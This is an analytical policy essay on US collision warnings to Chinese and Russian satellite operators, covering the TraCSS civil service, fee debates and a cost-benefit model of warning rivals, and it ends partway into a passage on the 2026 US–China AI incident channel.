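SpaceX reports to the FCC every six months under voluntary commitments. It made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres from June to November 2025. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives a total of over 355,000 for the year to May 2026. That leaves more than 206,000 for December to May, or about 1,130 a day. In October 2026 the company put the figure at about 1,000 a day. These are not counts of near misses, and a more cautious operator will manoeuvre more often.

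SpaceX listed the 20 objects that caused the most manoeuvres in the June to November period. Mediasat's *Китайські супутники та сміття виснажують апарати Starlink на орбіті* (2026) gives these figures from the list:

| Cause | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| Honghu-2, an experimental Chinese satellite | 1,143 |
| Yunyao-1, a Chinese satellite | 431 |
| Four fragments from a Chinese Long March 6A launched in 2022 | 1,748 |
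| Debris from China's 2007 anti-satellite test | 410 |
| American satellites and debris | 2,371 |
| Four Argentine satellites, now run by an American company | Over 2,000 |

The Chinese entries add up to 3,732 manoeuvres, about 2.5 per cent of the total. The American objects and the American-run Argentine satellites account for more. Mediasat counts seven Chinese objects in all, so a single fragment seems to have caused all 410 manoeuvres linked to the 2007 test, almost nineteen years after China destroyed the satellite.

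These numbers don't support the idea that China is the main cause of Starlink's manoeuvres, but they also don't show who keeps plans secret. SpaceX told the FCC that missing ephemerides, "particularly from operators of maneuvering satellites", increased the risk of collision. According to Altagrove, SpaceX also complained that some operators stopped uploading ephemerides to Space-Track for long periods.

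At the International Astronautical Congress in Antalya on 6 October 2026, Nicolls showed a chart of operators that do not share their ephemerides. Chinese and Russian satellites accounted for most of the problem, but the chart also included operators from the United States, Europe and Japan, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*. In 2026 Starlinks had dodged about 650 of other operators' manoeuvring satellites. Only about half of these had operators that shared their plans, which no treaty requires them to do.

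SpaceX said that some operators are protecting commercial information, and that others would like to share their plans but can't get permission from their governments. A government might have good reasons to refuse, since a rival that knows an imaging satellite's future path knows when to hide things from it. The United States also withholds the orbits of its secret satellites. SpaceX has about two-thirds of the active satellites in low Earth orbit, so it has more to gain from other operators' data than anyone else.

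The company has tried to manage without that data. Its Stargaze system uses more than 31,000 navigation cameras on Starlink satellites to watch passing objects, and Nicolls estimated that it tracks about 90 per cent of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink orbits. SpaceX offers free collision screening to all operators through a website. However, Stargaze can detect a manoeuvre only after it has begun, as it did in both of SpaceX's examples.

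Chinese operators share much less. China publishes its space station's orbit daily, and its agencies and companies sometimes write about a particular conjunction. But the AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop Key Findings* (2025) records that China "still does not share ephemerides or maneuver plans". Participants at the Hawaii workshop found that contacting China took too much work to sustain as constellations grew.

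Some operators outside China are also hard to reach. One operator at the workshop had found 1,600 satellites in its part of space but had contact details for only about half of them. It emailed the roughly 60 operators whose addresses it had, and eight replied.

The participants hoped that China would publish ephemerides for Guowang and Qianfan, two constellations planned to total about 28,000 satellites. A year later, Chinese operators were still prominent in Nicolls's chart.

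## The move of collision warnings to a civil agency

Operators that share their plans with the United States have mostly uploaded them to the military's Space-Track site. In June 2018 President Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3, which called for a civilian agency to take over most of the military's dealings with other operators.

### Why the job is moving

Trump wanted the armed forces to concentrate on "maintaining access to and freedom of action in space". He therefore wanted a civil agency to "be responsible for the publicly releasable portion of the DoD catalog" and chose the Commerce Department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. The Defense Department was to keep the authoritative catalogue, so the military still runs the radars and calculates the orbits.

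The Space Force supports the move. A spokesperson said in 2025 that it would let the squadrons focus on their military mission as adversaries contest space. Audrey Schaffer, an industry executive, said the service would no longer be "the Call Center for Space Safety for the whole world". Trade groups also told Congress that civilian control "prevents the conflation of space safety with military control", according to Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space office at risk of cuts*.

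Foreign users were already uneasy about the warning service's military links in 2011, so the move to a civil agency should matter to Chinese operators in particular. But the new service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), relies on the military's catalogue and software, so a Chinese controller who doubts the Space Force's numbers has little reason to trust them more when the Commerce Department sends them.

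### The 2018 amendment

Congress then amended section 2274, the 2009 law on sharing tracking data, in August 2018. The law had only required the Secretary of Defense to determine that sharing was "consistent with the national security interests of the United States". Since 1 January 2024, he may share data with outsiders only as far as he finds it "necessary to meet the national security interests of the United States", according to the US Code. The same limit applies to data he obtains from them.

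The old test barred sharing only if it would harm national security. Read strictly, the new test also bars sharing that is harmless and merely helpful, such as a routine warning to a foreign university. Congress presumably expected Commerce to have taken over by 2024, but test users didn't get the first version of TraCSS until that September. If the military had stopped sharing in January, most operators would have lost their warnings for months.

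The military's free worldwide service was still running in 2025, according to *Advancing Concepts for Global Coordination on SSA*, by Borowitz, Pérez Hernández and colleagues. General Whiting called the warnings to China and Russia regular in April 2024, so those continued after the change too.

The Secretary could plausibly find these warnings necessary, because debris from a wrecked Chinese satellite could hit an American military one. The law leaves that judgement to him and doesn't require him to publish it. A court is unlikely to review it, because the section bans lawsuits. The amendment therefore gives a future Secretary a reason to stop warning rivals but doesn't force him to.

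### What TraCSS does

TraCSS checks for conjunctions about every four hours, more often than the military does. Twice a day it compares every catalogued object with every other. In between, it makes four shorter runs that look only for conjunctions involving satellites on a selected list. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, which runs TraCSS, excludes "non-commercial assets" from that list, according to its handbook. A Chinese military satellite would therefore be checked against the whole catalogue only twice a day, although the shorter runs would still detect a conjunction between it and a listed satellite.

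Registered operators can also upload a planned manoeuvre and usually learn within minutes whether the new path is clear.

TraCSS has adopted the military's current criteria for emergencies, which Borowitz and colleagues set out. In low Earth orbit, an approach qualifies if the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000, the predicted miss distance is under 1 km, and the approach is less than three days away. The probability threshold has apparently replaced the 200 m height limit that Bird described in 2010. The European Union's tracking service typically sets its highest alert at 1 in 2,000, so an operator registered with both services could get an emergency notice from one but not the other.

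In its *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025), the Office of Space Commerce promises to make most of the data public. This would include operators' own ephemerides and manoeuvre plans, a notification for every emergency, and accurate orbits without their covariance. With those orbits, a Chinese operator could locate debris much more precisely than from the public two-line elements, but without the covariance it still could not calculate collision probabilities.

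It is unclear how much of this the Office has delivered. Borowitz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TraCSS posted all emergency events openly on its website. But the June 2026 handbook lists neither the emergency notifications nor the accurate orbits among the public products, and describes the public data service as "coming soon".

The help desk's hours are also awkward for Asia. In summer, the staff work from 12:00 to 03:30 universal time and answer emails that arrive after hours on the next shift. A controller who wrote at noon in Beijing would wait until eight in the evening for a reply.

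### How operators and governments join

An operator applies on the TraCSS website, giving its name, the country of its headquarters, a list of its satellites and a contact who can be reached at any time. Once the Office approves the account, the operator receives conjunction data messages for its own satellites and can look up other members' emergency contacts. The Office encourages operators to submit ephemerides and manoeuvre plans, which then become public. Reports of malfunctions and of manoeuvres that an operator is only considering stay within the US government.

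A government can have one read-only account, after the Office has checked that the agency applying has the authority to run it. The account shows the messages for every satellite linked to the country through the operator's headquarters, the launch licence, the communications licence, the remote-sensing licence or the United Nations registration. A satellite can be linked to more than one country. Egypt, which already has an account, can presumably see messages for the Egyptian satellite that the Chinese Kinetica-1 rocket launched in December 2025, and China presumably could too if it had an account.

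Membership has grown quickly:

| Date | Organisations | Satellites | Government accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 10 | | None |
| February 2026 | 17 | | None |
| June 2026 | 52, in 21 countries | Over 11,000 | 2 |
| November 2026 | 90 | Over 15,580 | 13 |

The June figures come from the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Goes Global*. The last row comes from the office's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). That overview is headed August 2026 but dates its count to November, which may be a mistake. The 13 governments, which do not include China or Russia, are those of Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

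### Whether Chinese and Russian operators can register

The published terms do not exclude Chinese or Russian operators. An operator account is open to any company, government or international body with "legal decision-making authority over the operation of a spacecraft", and the policy has no nationality requirement. Borowitz, who is the Office's head of international engagement, and her colleagues say the service is for operators around the world.

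The Office can still refuse them, however. It must approve each account, and it can close one for breaking the rules or "for any other reason, with no notice". Neither the policy nor the handbook explains how the Office would treat an application from a Chinese state company or a Russian military unit. Chinese or Russian firms could already be among the 90 organisations, since the Office has named only some of them.

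A Chinese operator may have its own reasons to stay out. If it uploads its plans, anyone can read them, including foreign armed forces. It could join without uploading anything, but it would still have to list its satellites and give a contact.

The two governments have discussed a different arrangement. Richard DalBello, then the head of the Office, met Chinese counterparts in Azerbaijan in October 2023, after the US commerce secretary visited China. SpaceNews connected the meeting to his plan for a "globally federated system" of national and regional tracking services. Under such a system, China could exchange data through its own service, and its operators would not need accounts with the American one. The Wolf Amendment doesn't seem to prevent this, because it does not cover the Commerce Department. But people familiar with the talks told SpaceNews that no further meetings were planned.

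### Who warns them in the meantime

For now, the military still issues the warnings. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that TraCSS, the civil system, will at first run alongside the military's Space-Track, and that the military will eventually stop "routinely" providing the same services. Warnings to China can therefore still go to the addresses registered with Space-Track, and warnings to Russia can still go through diplomatic channels.

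According to Borowitz and colleagues, TraCSS also tries to notify unregistered operators when one of their satellites is in an emergency, which is similar to what the military has done for China and Russia since 2010. This requires a contact address that somebody reads, and the Office hasn't said in its published documents whether Commerce will inherit the contacts that China gave the Pentagon under the 2014 arrangement. Public alerts would help because a Chinese controller could read them without registering or waiting for an email.

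The military may keep some of these warnings permanently. In the handbook, the Office leaves it responsible for traffic management that involves Defense Department satellites or national security. That would include warning a Chinese operator whose satellite is approaching an American military one, which the amended section 2274 would allow. Responsibility is less clear when debris threatens a Chinese satellite, and each agency could assume that the other was handling the warning.

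### The attempt to cancel TraCSS

In 2025 the second Trump administration tried to end the programme, which the first had ordered. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included no money for TraCSS and would have cut the Office's funding from about $65 million to $10 million. Officials argued that the Biden administration had failed to finish the system and that private companies had meanwhile shown they could do the work.

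Seven trade groups representing about 450 companies asked Congress to save TraCSS. One of the groups represents firms that sell tracking services and might have gained customers if TraCSS had closed. DalBello, who had left the Office, accused the administration of trying to "wish into existence this imaginary solution". He said that the companies were not ready, that nobody had settled how they would be paid, and that TraCSS had received no money until 2023. Charles Galbreath, a retired Space Force colonel, warned that the job would return to the Space Force as "an unfunded mandate".

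Cancellation alone would not have ended the warnings to China and Russia, because the military was still sending them. But it would have left the military serving every operator indefinitely, under a law that now allows it to share only what national security requires.

Congress gave the Office $52.5 million for 2026, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. For 2027, the administration asked for only $11 million and proposed to "containerize the beta version of TraCSS for historical reference". ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* treats this as stopping development. Taylor Jordan, the Office's director, told a House subcommittee that the work would continue. But the Office seems unlikely to be able to develop and run the system for long on a fifth of its budget, and an archived version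 would not issue warnings.

TraCSS also missed its planned full release in January 2026. The Office still calls its members pilot users, although an industry source told FedScoop that the system is essentially operational.

### The end of the promise of free service

In the 2018 directive, Trump declared that basic tracking data and traffic services should be available "free of direct user fees". He removed those words on 18 December 2025 in an executive order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025). The services are now to be available for "commercial and other relevant use", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

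The order permits fees but does not impose them. ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees* reports that Jordan told a conference in March 2026 that the order "gives us the flexibility to go look at that". The Office of Space Commerce has been inconsistent in describing whether basic services are free. Its *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*, from July 2025, repeated the earlier promise of free basic services. The June 2026 announcement about government accounts left out that promise, but the handbook issued the same month still offers "free, basic" services.

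Supporters of fees can argue that a service that paid for itself would avoid the repeated fights over its budget because it would not depend on Congress each year. According to a 2025 AMOS Conference workshop, the Office was already looking for ways to make TraCSS self-sufficient. The cost per satellite would be low, since the $55 million a year saved by closing TraCSS is about $3,500 a year for each of the 15,580 satellites. Charlie Powell, a White House science official, also wants policy to take account of private investment in tracking, including SpaceX's free Stargaze service.

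But a flat fee would fall mostly on SpaceX, which has by far the largest fleet and could rely on Stargaze instead. If SpaceX left and took more than half of the registered satellites with it, the fee for everyone else would more than double, and others might leave too. *What problem is charging for Space Situational Awareness supposed to solve?*, an opinion article from ISS Tracker, argues that such decisions could make sense for each company while leaving everyone with less shared data.

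The article also questions whether Commerce has the power to charge for its service. Agencies generally need permission from Congress to charge fees, and a president's directive cannot supply it. Congress gave the Pentagon that permission in section 2274, which lets it recover its costs from outsiders who sign an agreement, but has passed no such law for Commerce's service.

Jordan has suggested that operators could share data instead of paying a fee. Data would suit the purpose of the service better than money, because manoeuvre plans are what the system lacks most. It would also be the hardest condition for Chinese operators to meet, since their government has so far not allowed the release of most of these plans.

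It would be hard to charge for the warnings that China and Russia receive now. Russia is not known to have asked for them. China asked for faster delivery in 2014 but did not agree to pay, and an operator owes nothing for an unsolicited email about a collision. If the Office warned only paying customers, it would have to withhold emergency notices from many of the operators that are hardest to coordinate with. A more workable plan would keep emergency notices free for everyone and charge for routine messages and manoeuvre checks. Chinese and Russian operators would then get roughly what they get today but would have one more reason not to register.

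## Why it can pay to warn a rival

If the Commerce Department charged Chinese and Russian operators for collision warnings, they would be paying for something that also protects American satellites. When a Chinese satellite breaks up, its fragments cross the paths of other countries' spacecraft. This shared exposure, in which one party's accident also harms its rivals, gives the United States a selfish reason to help. How strong that reason is depends mostly on how much the fragments would harm American operators and how much the United States would gain from the rival's loss.

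### The sender's calculation

Suppose a rival's satellite faces a collision with probability p. If the collision happens, the fragments will damage other satellites for years, causing a total loss D. The country that could have sent a warning will bear a share s of that loss but gain V from its rival losing a satellite, so its net loss from the collision is s·D − V.

A warning rarely removes the whole risk, since the rival may ignore it or be unable to move. If it removes a share r, the probability falls from p to p·(1 − r), and the sender saves p·r·(s·D − V) on average. The warning may also bring side benefits b, such as goodwill or a better idea of who controls the satellite. Its cost, c, includes both the work of sending it and the harm from disclosing the tracking data. The sender gains from warning if

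p·r·(s·D − V) + b > c

There are no public estimates of V or c for any real warning, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. A conjunction has p = 0.001, ten times the usual threshold for a manoeuvre, and a warning would halve the risk (r = 0.5). The fragments would do $500 million of damage, of which the sender would bear 40 per cent, or $200 million. The rival's loss would be worth $50 million to the sender, so the collision would cost the sender $150 million overall. The warning lowers the chance of a collision by 0.0005, so it is worth $75,000 to the sender before counting b and c.

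Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change from the example | Value of the warning before b and c |
|---|---|
| None | $75,000 |
| The rival mostly ignores warnings (r = 0.05) | $7,500 |
| The probability is only at the usual threshold (p = 0.0001) | $7,500 |
| The sender bears a quarter of the damage (s = 0.25) | $37,500 |
| The fragments do less damage (D = $100 million) | −$5,000 |
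| The two countries are at war (V = $300 million) | −$50,000 |

The sign depends only on whether s·D is larger than V. In the original example, the sender breaks even at V = $200 million. The other two quantities, p and r, determine the size of the gain or loss, so a warning that nobody reads is worth almost nothing but does no harm beyond its cost. In the war case, a warning that works hurts the sender, because it saves a satellite whose loss would have been worth more to the sender than the debris would have cost. The sender should then warn only if b exceeds c by more than $50,000.

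Most of the value comes from a few very dangerous conjunctions. If the collision probability were 7 per cent, as it was for NASA's Terra satellite in 2007, and the other values were unchanged, a warning would be worth $5.25 million, as much as 700 warnings at the usual threshold.

V can also be negative. Nobody in Washington would gain from the death of a crew on the Chinese space station, so a warning about the station would make sense even if fragments from a collision threatened no other spacecraft.

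### What a collision costs

Economists treat debris as an external cost, one that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) argue in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* that operators launch too many satellites because they ignore the collision risk they create for each other. An operator who launched fewer would only leave the profits to competitors. In their model, an internationally agreed annual fee on each satellite would raise the industry's long-run value in 2040 from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion, though they call these projections order-of-magnitude approximations.

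The fee is meant to make operators pay for the risk they impose on others. It starts at roughly $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and reaches about $235,000 in 2040. These figures suggest that the harm operators do to each other is large and growing, but they don't give a value for D because they are based on the presence of an intact satellite. Rao and his colleagues assumed that debris could never multiply in a runaway chain of collisions, so their estimates are probably too low.

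Unlike such a fee, a warning needs no international agreement, because the operator who receives it wants to save its own satellite. A Chinese controller who moves a satellite out of a fragment's path also protects American spacecraft from the debris a collision would create, even if the controller cares only about the Chinese satellite.

*Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris* (Locke, Colvin and colleagues, 2024), from NASA's policy office, is a closer guide to D. It puts the yearly cost of debris to all operators in low Earth orbit at $115 million to $692 million. Warnings and manoeuvres account for only $25 million to $29 million of this. The rest comes from mission-ending collisions with pieces too small to track.

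Most of the harm comes from small debris that nobody can warn about. Collisions between large objects are one of the main sources of this debris. The best chance to deal with it is before the collision, when there are only two objects, both catalogued, and one may have an engine that can move it out of the way.

The range is wide because scientists disagree about very small debris. Estimates of the number of pieces 1 mm or larger in low Earth orbit run from 30 million to 1.8 billion. Locke and colleagues used three models, and the one from the tracking company LeoLabs excludes pieces under 5 mm because satellites seem to fail less often than they would if such pieces could disable them.

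Locke and colleagues also studied a medium-sized spacecraft that its owner could either remove from orbit or abandon. Abandoning it would cost other operators between $800,000 and $26 million over 30 years, during which it would have an average of 0.006 to 0.012 large collisions. If collisions did all the damage, each would cost about $70 million to $4 billion. The upper figure is surely too high, because in that model the spacecraft does much of its harm by shedding tiny flakes as its surface wears away. However, the model counts damage only within the 30 years, so it would miss much of the harm from a collision late in that period.

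The World Economic Forum's *Clear Orbit, Secure Future* (2026) gives larger totals, projecting that debris will cost between $25.8 billion and $42.3 billion from 2025 to 2035, even without a major collision. The projection assumes many more satellites, and interrupted services account for more than half of the total. The report also cites an expert estimate that six breakups produced about half of the fragments now in low Earth orbit. If costs are proportional to the number of fragments, those six breakups cost an average of about $2 billion to $3.5 billion each over the decade. They were the worst on record, though, and an ordinary collision would cost much less.

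The illustrative figure of $500 million is therefore plausible for a serious collision, but the damage could be lower. Near the bottom of NASA's range, the sender's share of the damage would be less than the $50 million it gains from the rival's loss, so self-protection would not justify warning about any satellite that the sender would like to see gone. It would still justify warning about the many satellites whose loss would gain the United States nothing.

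Altitude matters too, because debris in high orbits stays up for so long. According to the OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy* (2026), the number of pieces of debris above 700 km changed little between 2023 and 2025. A warning about a satellite at 850 km could prevent damage for generations, although any calculation that discounts future costs will give little weight to the later damage.

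### How much of the damage falls on the United States

In the NASA study, American operators bear between $30 million and $171 million of the yearly cost. That is about a quarter of the total in all three models, well below the 40 per cent in the example. The American share is much higher by number of satellites, at least two-thirds, since Lawler (2026), in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, counts more than 10,000 Starlinks and 5,000 other satellites. The two shares differ partly because Locke and colleagues weighted satellites by cost, and a Starlink is cheap compared with a large government satellite. The Starlink fleet has also grown since their study.

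Lawler helped to develop the CRASH Clock, which shows how heavily satellites depend on avoiding each other. It gives the average time until a possible collision in low Earth orbit if every satellite suddenly lost the ability to manoeuvre and control its orientation. The calculation, which Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, explain, treats satellites like molecules in a gas. For satellites in one thin shell around the Earth,

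collisions per second = ½ · n² · A · v · (volume of the shell)

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which two of them might touch, and v is their typical relative speed. In the busiest Starlink shell in June 2025, at about 550 km, there was roughly one satellite for every 5 million cubic kilometres. They move at about 10 km per second relative to each other, however, and Thiele and colleagues count any pass within 10 m as a possible collision. This gives about 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days, in that shell alone. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites in the shell would quadruple the rate.

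For all of low Earth orbit, including debris and rocket bodies, the expected time from losing control of satellites to a possible collision fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page gives 3.0 days for 20 March 2026, and the latest version of the paper gives 2.5 days for 4 May. At 2.5 days, there is a 33 per cent chance of a possible collision within 24 hours of losing control.

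The numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reported that the first version of the paper estimated 2.8 days, and the researchers revised their method after feedback. With a smaller estimate of how close satellites must come to touch, the June 2025 figure would be 23 days instead of 5.5. The trend is more reliable, since the figure also falls steeply under the smaller estimate, from 701 days in 2018.

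The CRASH Clock shows whose satellites are most exposed. In June 2025 the average wait for a possible collision involving a Starlink was about 6 days, only slightly longer than the wait for any possible collision, so roughly nine in ten possible collisions involved an American satellite. The Clock does not predict what would follow a single Chinese collision, because most satellites would still be able to dodge. The true value of s probably lies between the quarter that NASA's costs imply and nine-tenths.

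An extra cloud of debris would be more disruptive now than in 2018, because operators already rely on constant avoidance and would have to avoid the new debris too. Lawler notes that cataloguing half of the debris from a collision typically takes about 100 days. Operators would carry on after a major collision, but with more risk and more work. Thiele and colleagues compare such a collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill rather than to the sudden end of spaceflight.

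American operators would probably absorb these losses themselves. The 1972 Liability Convention makes launching states responsible for damage their satellites do to others, but Rao and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove where a small fragment came from.

Most of the gain from a warning would go to SpaceX, which owns most of the exposed satellites, but the military sends the warning and discloses its tracking data. If the Space Force considered only its own satellites, it would value a warning much less than the country as a whole should.

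### Whether the warning changes anything

According to Silverstein, a warning removes risk only if the recipient gets it in time and trusts it, the satellite can move, and the new path is clear. If each of these four conditions held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41 per cent.

r also leaves out any risk that the rival would have removed without help. If a Chinese operator's own radar has already found the fragment, an American email adds little. As China's tracking improves, r should fall, and the illustrative value of 0.5 may already be too high for many Chinese satellites.

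For some of the most dangerous objects r is zero, because dead satellites and rocket bodies cannot manoeuvre in response to a warning. Many heavy ones drift in the dense clusters of objects at an altitude of around 1,000 km, where the World Economic Forum puts the chance of a serious collision by 2032 at 29 per cent.

The old American figures do not show that r is low for working satellites as well, because r is the share of the risk removed, not the share of warnings that lead to a manoeuvre. Between the beginning of 2010 and June 2011, operators around the world made more than 100 manoeuvres after American notices, while Russia and China alone received about 400 notices in the last year of that period. But if an operator receives ten warnings and further tracking shows that nine of the approaches are harmless, it removes nearly all of the risk by moving once.

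Locke and colleagues found that taking extra measurements of high-risk conjunctions would pay for itself even on pessimistic assumptions. This suggests that a sender that wants to protect its own satellites should try to raise r by focusing on the few worst cases and making sure those warnings reach a controller.

### Why the sender needs nothing in return

If the inequality holds, the United States gains from warning China about debris even if China never warns it about anything. China needs no reward for acting on the warning, since it wants to keep its satellite. Arms control, by contrast, often resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. That is why governments ask for reciprocity and verification in arms control.

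That helps explain how the practice could survive years of unanswered emails. The rival's silence makes r harder to estimate and may mean that r is low, but it is not a betrayal that the sender has to punish.

Sharing manoeuvre plans is a harder problem, at least for military satellites. Suppose that each country's plans, once published, are worth 3 units to both countries, because either could lose a satellite in a collision. Suppose also that publishing costs a country 4 units in lost secrecy. The payoffs below, which are also illustrative, give the American result first and the Chinese second:

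| | China publishes | China keeps its plans secret |
|---|---|---|
| **United States publishes** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **United States keeps its plans secret** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better by keeping its plans secret, whatever the other does, but if both do so they get 0 instead of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it they need a way to make one country's openness depend on the other's. If secrecy were worth only 1 unit, each would publish without waiting for the other. SpaceX appears to be in that position. It publishes its satellites' planned paths even though many other operators don't, presumably because it has little to hide and many satellites to protect.

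Two operators have to communicate to decide which satellite should move, but neither has to give up much. When China's space agency told NASA in 2025 to hold still while it moved its own satellite, both agencies wanted the same outcome and only had to avoid moving at the same time.

The United States has little bargaining power because it has reason to send the warnings even if it gets nothing in return. If the warnings protect American satellites, stopping them would hurt the United States too, so China would have good reason to doubt a threat to end them unless Chinese operators shared their plans. Washington would do better to bargain with services that mainly benefit the recipient, such as help in planning manoeuvres.

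### Helping a rival keep a military satellite

One objection is that the Chinese and Russian armed forces use some of these satellites. An imaging satellite that avoids a collision because of an emailed American warning might one day help aim missiles at American ships. This objection amounts to a claim that V in the inequality is large.

The military argument for withholding warnings does not apply to most satellites. Rao and colleagues report that 430 of the 1,957 satellites in orbit in December 2018 had acknowledged military users, though some commercial satellites also serve armed forces. Even for a military satellite, withholding warnings is a very poor way to do damage. The United States sent China 147 notices in the year to June 2011. If each had concerned a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision and had led China to halve it, then without the notices China would have lost, on average, one more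 satellite about every 14 years. The United States could not have chosen which satellite or when, and China could have launched a replacement long before the debris fell out of orbit.

The United States might also be blamed for a collision it had not warned about. If a Chinese military satellite broke up during a crisis over Taiwan, commanders in Beijing might suspect an attack. The United States would then have to persuade them that it had seen the debris coming and had only withheld a warning. That danger reduces V when tensions are high, although it might matter little once the two countries were openly fighting.

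The United States has reason to warn military operators as well as civilian ones, because fragments of a spy satellite are just as dangerous as those of a weather satellite. If it warned only civilian operators, China would also eventually notice which of its spacecraft never got a warning.

The two countries haven't fought a war, so the record can't settle whether this objection holds in one. The nearest case is the warnings to Russia after 2022, because the United States was helping Ukraine fight Russia, though its own forces weren't fighting. On the illustrative numbers, the United States would be right to stop warning a wartime enemy about collision risks to the enemy's most valuable satellites.

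### Giving away what the sensors can see

Each warning discloses something about American tracking, even though the military withholds some of the data. A critic can accept that debris harms everyone and still think these disclosures make c too high. This may be the hardest objection to answer, because the direct benefit in the example is only about $11 million a year (147 warnings worth $75,000 each). If the disclosures did more harm than that and the side benefits were small, the United States should not send the warnings.

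Most of the harm from revealing American tracking accuracy probably came early, however. Suppose a Chinese operator checks the American position in each message against its own more accurate one. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the messages are independent, its estimate of American accuracy after N messages is off by about 1/√(2N) of the true value. That is about 22 per cent after 10 messages and 7 per cent after 100. China has been receiving warnings since 2010, so it should learn little new from one more, unless the Americans have installed a better sensor and the messages suddenly become more accurate.

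The military can make its data less precise to protect its secrets, but then the recipient learns less from each warning and may stop trusting the sender. So a lower c tends to mean a lower r. The best compromise is probably to give accurate positions for the debris and say little about how and when the sensors observed it.

Only officials with access to secret assessments could calculate c properly. The United States has continued the warnings under presidents of both parties, which suggests that those presidents thought c was acceptable, or at least that nobody found it alarming enough to end the practice. This doesn't show that they were right.

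### Carelessness and free-riding

Safety measures can encourage people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Rao and colleagues give the example of companies that will tolerate a 0.1 per cent annual chance of losing a satellite. If better technology reduces the risk below that, the companies will launch more satellites until it is back at 0.1 per cent. In their model, even a free service that removed half of all debris every year would recover at most 9.5 per cent of the value that overcrowding destroys. At worst, it would attract enough new launches to increase the losses by about 3 per cent.

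Collision warnings might have the same effect. Rao and colleagues also simulated better collision avoidance and found that a fee would bring similar gains whether or not avoidance improved, so better avoidance does not correct the incentive to launch too many satellites.

Warnings probably have little influence on decisions to launch. By Rao and colleagues' figures, the average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015. If a satellite has ten such years ahead of it, and warnings cut its annual chance of destruction by 0.1 percentage points, they are worth about $21,000 a year to its owner, or 1 per cent of the annual profit. Few companies would launch a satellite for that reason, and a government that wants its own constellation has stronger motives.

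There is also little sign that warnings make governments more willing to create debris. Russia destroyed a satellite in 2021 after more than a decade of American collision warnings, so the warnings evidently didn't prevent it. But they also gave Russia little protection from the debris, since most of the dangerous fragments were too small to track. The United States began warning all operators at about the same time, so there is no unwarned group for comparison, and it is impossible to rule out that the warnings caused some extra carelessness.

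Free-riding means letting another party pay for something that both need. If China had relied on free American warnings to save money, it would have had little reason to build its own tracking sites and plan its own satellites to watch for debris. This would have cost the United States very little, because the squadron's software screens active satellites regardless of who owns them.

Chinese and Russian operators receive the warnings for free and mostly do not share their manoeuvre plans. They might be just as secretive without the warnings, but the free service gives them no reason to change.

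### Reputation as the motive

The United States may have sent the warnings mainly to look responsible. Clark reported that Frank Rose in 2011 called the notices "an important confidence building measure" and a basis for further diplomatic, military and scientific contacts. The administration was also promoting rules of conduct in space at the time. If so, the argument about shared exposure was a later explanation for the practice.

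Under the inequality, a warning can be worth sending for goodwill alone, even if the rival ignores it, as long as b is larger than c. A government can also have both motives. General William Shelton, then the head of Air Force Space Command, gave the other one, preventing debris, in the same period. He said that "debris begets debris" and that nobody had found a practical way to remove it.

The motive for the warnings affects when they would stop. A government that cared only about its reputation would lose interest once the warnings brought neither publicity nor goodwill, while one that wanted to protect its own satellites would keep sending them quietly to operators who never answered, as the United States has largely done. It published detailed figures in 2011 and has since mentioned the warnings mostly in passing, which counts against reputation as its only motive.

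A government intent on protecting its own satellites would have tried hard to make its warnings work. But the United States sent its warnings to China through an embassy for about five years, until China asked for a faster route, and it seems to have kept using diplomatic channels for Russia even longer. That looks more like an agency doing an easy, routine job than a country determined to prevent every collision it could. The warnings may have continued largely out of habit, since no official had much reason to stop sending them to these two countries.

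## AI incidents across borders and the 2026 US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI risks. The channel is the closest AI counterpart to the US collision warnings, except that both countries would send notices through it.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Export controls on AI chips were not up for negotiation. China did not accept immediately but had agreed by the end of the week.

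### What the two governments announced

The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
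| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

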